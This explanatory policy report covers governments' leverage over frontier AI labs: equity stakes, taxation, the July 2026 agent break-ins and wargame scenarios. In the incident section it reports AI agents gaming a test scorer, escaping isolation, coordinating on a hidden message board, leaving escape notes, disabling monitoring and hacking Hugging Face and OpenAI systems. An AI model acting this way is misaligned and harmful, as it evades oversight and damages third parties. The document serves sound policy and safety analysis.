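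Voters might be a stronger source of pressure than the Treasury. Under Sanders's plan, a 10% fall in AI share prices would eventually cut each person's yearly payment by about $100. A family of four that lost $400 after a safety order would have a reason to complain to Congress. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund for decades, and Governor Bill Walker suffered politically after he cut it sharply in 2016. An AI dividend could give millions of people a reason to defend the industry, even though voters currently reject its data centres.

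A different problem would arise if OpenAI gave the government shares and Anthropic did not, because the government would then profit when OpenAI took Anthropic's customers. One investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to gain favour with the administration. Companies may also give shares under pressure. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

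### Whether Congress could take the shares

Sanders wrote his transfer as an excise tax, which is a tax on an activity, in this case the AI business. The label matters because the Constitution requires any "direct" tax other than an income tax to be divided among the states in proportion to their populations. A tax on owning shares could be a direct tax, and dividing it that way would be almost impossible because AI fortunes are so concentrated in California. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on certain foreign profits but deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth itself.

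Courts also consider what a measure does, not just whether it is called a tax. No familiar excise takes half of a company along with half its votes, and the owners would call the bill a seizure that requires compensation. Sanders would have the better argument if the bill took only money. The votes and board seats make it useful for controlling AI, but they also make it look less like a tax. A voluntary stake avoids this dispute as long as the owners really agree to it.

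Another objection is economic. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a surprise tax on existing wealth does less damage than a yearly one, because nobody can undo past investments to avoid it. But investors may expect the government to tax them again. Under Sanders's bill they could be certain of it, since every new company would lose half its equity after passing $200 million in AI sales. Someone deciding whether to fund a start-up would take that future loss into account.

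### Whether profits and companies could leave

A software company can move its profits to another country more easily than its offices. Suppose an American lab earns $100 million from customers in Germany. If the lab's Irish subsidiary owns the rights to the model, the German branch can pay the subsidiary $90 million to use them, leaving Germany only $10 million to tax. Tax authorities challenge prices that look artificial, but the exclusive rights to a frontier model have no market price for comparison. A 15 per cent global minimum tax was meant to make such arrangements less rewarding, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main provisions.

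Shares in the parent company avoid much of this trouble. They are a claim on the whole group, so the owner benefits from profits in Dublin as well as in San Francisco. This is an advantage of the Sanders plan over a higher tax on profits.

The parent company might then try to leave the United States. Sanders's bill would keep treating it as American if its old shareholders still held more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the country. A company could avoid this by moving substantial business to its new home country. A founder could also start the next lab abroad, so that there would be no American company to convert. But leaving has drawbacks, because a lab needs chips, engineers and customers that are mostly in the United States or subject to its export rules.

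### Countries with little to tax

The findings in Sanders's bill describe AI as built on the collective knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. Most countries have no frontier lab, so they could lose wage tax revenue to automation and have no AI company to tax.

How much tax revenue countries without AI labs lose depends heavily on what the labs charge. Suppose companies in one such country replace $30 billion of wages a year with AI services from an American lab. If the government taxed those wages at 30 per cent, it loses $9 billion a year. If the AI costs $10 billion, the companies save $20 billion, and if they keep that as profit and pay 20 per cent tax, the government recovers $4 billion. If the AI costs $25 billion, they save only $5 billion and the government recovers $1 billion. Competition between labs therefore protects these countries' budgets by keeping prices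 down. Open-weight models also help, because local companies can run them without paying the developer.

Such a country can also tax what its residents buy. Many governments already make foreign companies collect value-added tax (VAT) on digital services, and they can easily include consumers' AI subscriptions. VAT raises much less from AI that businesses use, because businesses can normally reclaim the VAT on their purchases and charge it only on what they sell.

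A special tax on the revenue of foreign technology companies would catch more, but the United States can punish countries that impose one. Canada had passed a 3 per cent digital services tax, aimed mostly at large American companies. Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and two days later Canada dropped the tax, hours before the first payments were due. Canada is rich, has a capable tax authority and already had the law in force, but it gave way because it needed access to the American market, as most smaller countries do.

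Governments with savings can buy shares instead. State investment funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have put money into frontier labs. Other funds may have to wait for a public listing, and Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Returns from buying early could replace some lost tax revenue if AI companies keep growing, but the fund would still be a small shareholder in a company governed by American law.

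## When companies and their AI agents moved first: the break-ins of July 2026

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. A government can take months over a tax, a chip licence or a purchase of shares. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI noticed only after it had ended.

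To measure how good its models were at attacking software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype played the largest part in the attack.

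Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and they put much of their effort into fooling the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, but the check they were trying to get around apparently didn't exist.

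Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also got into accounts at other companies. On 19 July, before OpenAI had established that its agents were responsible, more of them broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

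Other labs had similar incidents, so carelessness at one company can't explain the whole problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and concludes that the models behaved recklessly but did not try to hide what they were doing. Meta disclosed a case of its own, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. The evaluation group METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports.

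### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that an agent had also left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions.

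| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | May and 27 June | Agents were communicating and going online without permission |
| Hugging Face | By 13 July | An intruder was in its systems |
| FBI | Before about 20 July | Someone had hacked Hugging Face |
| The public | 16 July | The intruder was an autonomous AI agent |
| OpenAI | 19–20 July | The agents were its own |
| The public | 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's |
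| White House technology adviser | By 23 July | The contents of OpenAI's disclosure |
| METR | From 29 July | The agents' messages and recorded reasoning |
| California's attorney general | By 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert two days later led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

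OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, and that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Both statements needed correcting, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack about six days before OpenAI's alert, and the agents already had a way to produce the answers. A regulator who relied on the first account would have misunderstood the motive and overestimated OpenAI's monitoring.

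METR corrected the account of the motive, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of the agents' work. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, the break-in at OpenAI and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note it. They also admit that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

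Federal officials had reviewed one of the models involved, GPT-5.6, and cleared it for general release on 9 July, around the day the agents first tried to leave their test environment. But a review of releases doesn't cover a prototype that a company intends to keep for research, and the prototype did most of the damage.

### Who decided the response

OpenAI decided almost everything that happened next. It shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A committee of its own board oversaw the investigation. In August the company paused some training for two weeks and put a major training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

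OpenAI also wrote a rule for halting future jobs. Its monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the job if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026). Under this rule, someone would have had to justify continuing the test after the 27 June alert. But these agents can do a lot in an hour. In July, more than 50 of them joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

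The new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had detected this escape itself, an improvement on July.

OpenAI set out stricter rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier models now train without a live connection to the internet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rules, describes a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control system breaks down. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these barriers, and concedes that a more capable model might still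 get through.

Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim was hard to reconcile with the break-ins Anthropic had begun disclosing on 30 July. No federal official had the job of deciding which company was right, or whether a two-week pause was long enough.

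The US government had leverage over OpenAI. In the week after the disclosure, Sam Altman was in Washington seeking a quick release for the company's next model, and *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted government approval for it. Officials could have demanded safer testing in return, but any such condition would have been private, like the rest of the framework they presented to the labs in August.

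### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State officials acted before Congress did. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and California's followed on 30 September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, but it has no general power to decide how a lab trains or tests its models.

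On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, after disclosing only 27 cases to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that is right, an attorney general with subpoena power learned of about three times as many cases in a few months as the company had disclosed voluntarily.

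OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its admission in October that agents had disabled monitoring. Other labs may conclude that it is safer to publish less, which is an argument for making such reports compulsory.

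Bonta relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The fine is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count far more violations, for instance based on how many people saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices would matter more than the fine, but a contested case can last for years.

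California also has a law written for frontier labs, in force since January 2026. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to the public. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for a long time over whether the agents' behaviour met that standard.

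The warnings in May and June would have been even harder to fit into the law. Aviation investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes, but California's definition leaves out most near misses, even though in this case they gave about six weeks' notice of the attack. The public will also learn little from the reports labs do file. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot get them through public records requests and the state's first summary is due in 2027.

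### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress responded to the July disclosure within two days. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". A bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory security audits by accredited outside auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Kill Switch Act could have applied to the prototype, but it would not have helped in July because the attack ended before OpenAI knew that a model needed to be shut down.

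By 4 December Congress had three larger proposals before it, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most cautious, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, which would give the informal system of summer 2026 a basis in law. But a system built around releases could miss a prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

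The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap most directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which would make it easier for a victim such as Hugging Face to claim damages. Regulators could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. But the proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it were enacted in January 2027. By comparison, the July 2026 attack began about four days after OpenAI launched the first agents in that test.

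None of the three has passed either house. The current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What Brussels can do

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

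The Commission can now demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are stronger and much clearer than the export rule that Washington used to recall Claude Fable 5, because the law sets out the procedure and companies can challenge a decision in court.

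An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed a different part of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The delay mostly affects companies that build AI into particular products, and the Commission keeps its powers over frontier models.

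The larger gap is in work inside the labs. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The Commission could argue that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the attack. OpenAI states in its governance framework for European and Californian law that its risk procedures apply to released models and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

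### Models that outsiders have not seen

Laws that deal mainly with released models will matter less if labs keep their best models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control these internal models in tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

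This is the strongest evidence that the labs are ahead of the state. A company that never asks for permission to sell such a model could still use it to write code, find weaknesses in software and design the next model. Anthropic itself responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the events of July support that view.

Axios relied on insiders and referred to "many employees" without giving a number, but the companies' behaviour gives its report some support. In September OpenAI made the responsible decision, on its own, to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions.

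California gets limited information about this work. Its law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, according to the text that CounselStack publishes. The state therefore sees what a company concludes about its own models but doesn't get to test them.

Yet governments sometimes do know what AI companies are doing. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

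The labs answered publicly on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The NSA thus seems to have got some of the secrecy it wanted, but it got no public commitment to pause.

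The NSA was well placed to judge the danger, since few organisations know more about codes. It also has its own interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few labs. The companies may have had good reasons not to pause. Even so, the NSA asked for something it considered important to national security, and two private companies decided how much to grant.

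### Speed, information, expertise or will

The state's main weakness in July was a lack of information. OpenAI itself did not know about the attack, so officials could not have stopped it any faster than the company did, but they could have acted on the warnings in May and June if anyone had told them. A duty to report near misses would help, as would protection for employees who report them and a right for investigators to enter a lab without accepting its terms. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and open the worst to independent investigation, but companies can refuse. New powers to shut models down would not fix the lack of information.

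Speed matters most during an escape, and no official can follow thousands of agents in real time. Governments would do better to require automatic shutdown systems, test them without notice, and name someone who can order a shutdown at any hour. OpenAI's 35-second limit shows that a company can build a fast system, but after the failure in September, an outsider should check that it works.

Expertise is harder to assess. METR's three investigators were specialists but still had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. A regulator would need more people with these skills and a large computing budget, and building such a team takes years. But the cryptography dispute shows that a lack of expertise doesn't always explain a weak response. The NSA had the knowledge, and the labs had told the government what they had found. The government still made a request,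 whereas in June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an order within three days of a launch.

That contrast suggests that a lack of political will has been the main obstacle since July. By the end of that month, the president's technology adviser, Congress and the public all knew that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. California took four months to sue, and Congress still hadn't passed a law when December began. Lawmakers faced a difficult choice, because a badly written licensing law could entrench the largest companies or send research abroad. But a law that only required labs to report incidents like the one in May would have carried little of that risk, and Congress could have started there.

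## Officials in simulated crises: the RAND exercises

Few officials have handled an AI emergency, so researchers have designed simulated ones for them to practise on. The research institute RAND runs a series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI", to find out what the US government would need in such a crisis and what it lacks.

Each exercise lasts two hours and simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, in which cabinet members and other senior officials agree on advice for the president. Ten to sixteen players take these roles, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second round, the crisis has changed,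 usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record what the players needed to know and which abilities and plans they wished the government had.

By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the project. At two hours per exercise, that comes to 13 or 14 players each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

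The players include current and former officials, researchers, technologists and people from industry, but the mix varies a lot. Of the 50 people who played the Robot Insurgency scenario, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Another run had one official among 12 players. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations, so the findings partly reflect how researchers imagine officials would think.

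### Robot Insurgency: an attack with no known author

The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents carried out the attacks on their own. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

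RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, and each time the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A president could hardly prepare to fight China while being open with it about network security.

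Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. But players doubted that the government could do much more. They wanted to switch off the dangerous machines and leave the others running, but didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to identify infrastructure to protect.

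In the second round every group wanted to attack the agents, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

Most of these plans depended on companies. Manufacturers and operators would have to help with any shutdown, and many of the robots might come from abroad. The owners of the affected networks had the information about what the agents were doing. Players also expected to need the AI labs' help analysing the agents, because most of the experts work there.

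The players mainly found that they lacked knowledge, equipment and plans. They hardly discussed legal authority, although a government that ordered thousands of companies to switch off their machines would soon have to defend the order in court. Because the exercises simulated cabinet meetings without lawyers present, they may make such orders look easier than they are.

### Two Moonshots: a claim that officials could not check

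*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the second scenario, a race to AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

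Players often recommended public investment and looser energy rules to speed up American labs. They also considered giving the labs access to sensitive or classified government data. They disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

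Much of this depended on what each player meant by AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought the government had. They also had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to do so quickly. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on a company that had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking them for help. The scenario is a weaker test of whether a government can control a lab than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company in the scenario wants to work with Washington.

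### Viral Uplift: a pandemic from an AI-designed virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with the help of an AI model, causing a pandemic. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance, so the government would notice outbreaks early. They also wanted more intelligence on who was acquiring the weapons. They disagreed over whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made a familiar one worse, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

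These choices affect how much the government would need AI companies. Officials would usually need a developer's help to restrict its model, but disease surveillance relies mainly on hospitals and public health laboratories, which governments have long worked with. A state can therefore reduce some of the danger from AI without first gaining control of AI companies.

RAND has also studied slower crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, in which players had to prepare for the possibility that economic stability and public acceptance of institutions would collapse.

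### When the state has backed the developer

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded the model's developer, which makes its relationship with the company more awkward.

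The officials had no reliable way to test the model, so they depended on risk assessments that the developer chose to share. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Critics expect the same conflict of interest when governments own shares in AI labs. But public money gave the officials some leverage, because a government can require a company to share information about risks as a condition of funding or purchases.

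In the second round, another developer released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks, so the officials turned to defending vulnerable systems and working with allies. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

### Intelligence Rising: games in which companies can say no

The players in RAND's exercises all represent the government, so no company can refuse their requests or outwit them. Companies can do both in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

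*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn represents about two years. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

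In most games, the companies moved ahead of the governments early on. Government teams were dealing with problems from the last generation of AI while the companies built the next one. Some teams were still working on misinformation when companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale.

Governments became more involved as the most advanced AI approached. The Chinese government often nationalised its technology company late in the game. This changed little in some games, because the two Chinese teams had already been planning their moves together. American governments found nationalisation harder and usually formed a partnership with a company. The company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy its most advanced system, while the government provided military protection. American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had become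 too rich and influential by then.

That is a poor result for a government that wants to be decisive, because it takes on the defense of a project without gaining control over its most important decision. The company teams used their freedom badly. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI safety, and the company teams had often spent earlier turns warning governments about the danger.

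But the rules explain some of these results. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. An American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra test, representing resistance from Congress or the courts, which a Chinese team does not face. The game can't establish that companies will outpace governments or that China will find nationalisation easier, because its designers assumed both. It gives better evidence of how players respond to those conditions.

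The evidence also comes from only three facilitators, who had helped design the game and wrote down their own impressions of it with the help of a fourth researcher. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, including those who acted as China's leaders.

### AI 2027: a written scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a single story in detail. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it, so its resemblance to the games does not independently support them.

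In the story, China's government begins bringing its AI companies into one national project in 2026, and its spies steal the weights of a leading American model early in 2027. The American government uses the models of OpenBrain, a fictional frontier lab, and helps it improve its security, but at first leaves the company in charge. Then a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its developers. The government demands a larger role, and a joint committee of officials and company executives has to decide whether to continue.

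The story has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps developing AI at full speed because China is close behind, and the AI systems eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the second, the committee slows down and switches to safer systems. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer computing power from rival American companies to OpenBrain, and the United States later reaches an agreement with China. Humanity survives, but a few people on the committee hold enormous power. The American government is decisive in this ending, although its citizens have little say in its decisions.

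AI 2027's forecasts have changed since it was published. Even at publication, some of its authors expected the main events to come later than 2027. In December 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again as AI improved quickly. These changes matter for the scenario's politics because the American government's main difficulty in it is a lack of time. With three more years, officials could train their own experts and might not have to depend on OpenBrain's account of its system.

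### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at revealing missing plans. If experienced officials can't work out how to shut down a dangerous group of machines, the government has a problem even if rogue agents never attack. Exercises can also reveal habits of thought, such as how a player's definition of AGI determined how urgently they wanted to act.

However, RAND's method favours long lists of needs, because its notetakers look for capabilities the government should develop and the players don't have to pay for them or give up anything else. A finding that every group wanted rapid analysis of AI models shows that the need is easy to recognise, but not that it deserves more money than disease surveillance or secure communications.

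The exercises also cannot show how likely any crisis is. Girven describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Repeating a scenario tests how different people respond to the same invented events, but not how often such events would happen. Even 43 games of Intelligence Rising share one set of rules, so counting those that ended in nationalisation would not give its real-world probability.

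*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which participants estimated the chance that the US government would lead the development of a very advanced AI system. The central estimate was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 61 per cent. An estimate this uncertain is mostly a reason to prepare for both public and private development.

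The exercises are also weak at representing how real companies behave. In RAND's exercises, the script determines what the companies do. Players in Intelligence Rising can act for a company, but they have no shareholders, employees or customers to answer to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a real lab sometimes holds back a model when the players would not, although the players were deciding about much more powerful systems. Labs may understand their own likely reactions better than these exercises do. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading labs have been running their own war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products.

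The break-ins of July 2026 supported the RAND players' worry about attribution. It took about a week to establish whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the answer came from OpenAI. The recall of Claude Fable 5 went against the pattern in Intelligence Rising, because the government acted within days of the launch and the company obeyed. But the government had improvised the order from an old export rule. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August.

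## After the transition: states that no longer need their citizens' work

The RAND exercises are set in the near future, when people still serve as soldiers, police officers and tax collectors. After the transition, AI systems may do most of those jobs. A government could then be more powerful than any in history and have much less reason to care what its citizens want.

No country has been in this position, so the evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of arguments about what rulers need and research on states that depend on oil revenue.

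### Why rulers have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. It starts from the claim that modern states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't function without them.

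A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that wants people to pay taxes willingly has a reason to treat them decently. For this argument, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government to rulers' need for money and soldiers. Even a dictator needs secret police, who can refuse an order or side with protesters.

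In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many soldiers and police officers acted slowly and half-heartedly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited the vote partly to the troops' passive conduct.

Dependence on people's work has never guaranteed that rulers treat them well. Slave owners lived off the work of people they abused. Workers gain influence when they can withhold their work, which many have been unable to do. Even public schools had mixed origins. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose research Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that after violent internal conflicts, many rulers expanded schooling to teach children obedience.

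The premise is more plausible as a limit on how badly a state can treat its citizens, because a ruler who starves too many farmers and soldiers eventually runs out of food and loses the army.

### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving workers no other jobs to move to. The state would then no longer depend on its citizens. It would tax AI companies instead of wages. Its police and army would consist largely of machines, and surveillance systems could detect a protest before it began. AI might also draft and interpret the laws, until citizens could no longer understand them without AI's help.

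Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this step because they expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and controlling AI. If they are right, people keep their bargaining power and the rest of the argument doesn't follow.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that chose to keep people in these jobs anyway would be at a disadvantage against its rivals. Suppose two hostile countries have equally good armies, but one requires a human officer to approve every strike while the other lets an AI system decide in seconds. Generals in the first country will press their government to drop the rule. Companies that keep human managers face similar pressure from cheaper competitors. The strongest countries could end up being those whose citizens have the least influence, so Kulveit and colleagues regard national limits on AI as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together.

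This pressure is stronger when the contest is closer. Juries are slow and expensive, and rich democracies keep them because they can afford to. A country with a large lead in AI could likewise keep human judges and officers, but one that was barely keeping up might not risk it.

### How the losses could feed each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters who lost their jobs to AI made the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. The government, which now depends partly on its citizens' taxes, would instead be supporting them, and officials could silence critics by threatening to stop their payments.
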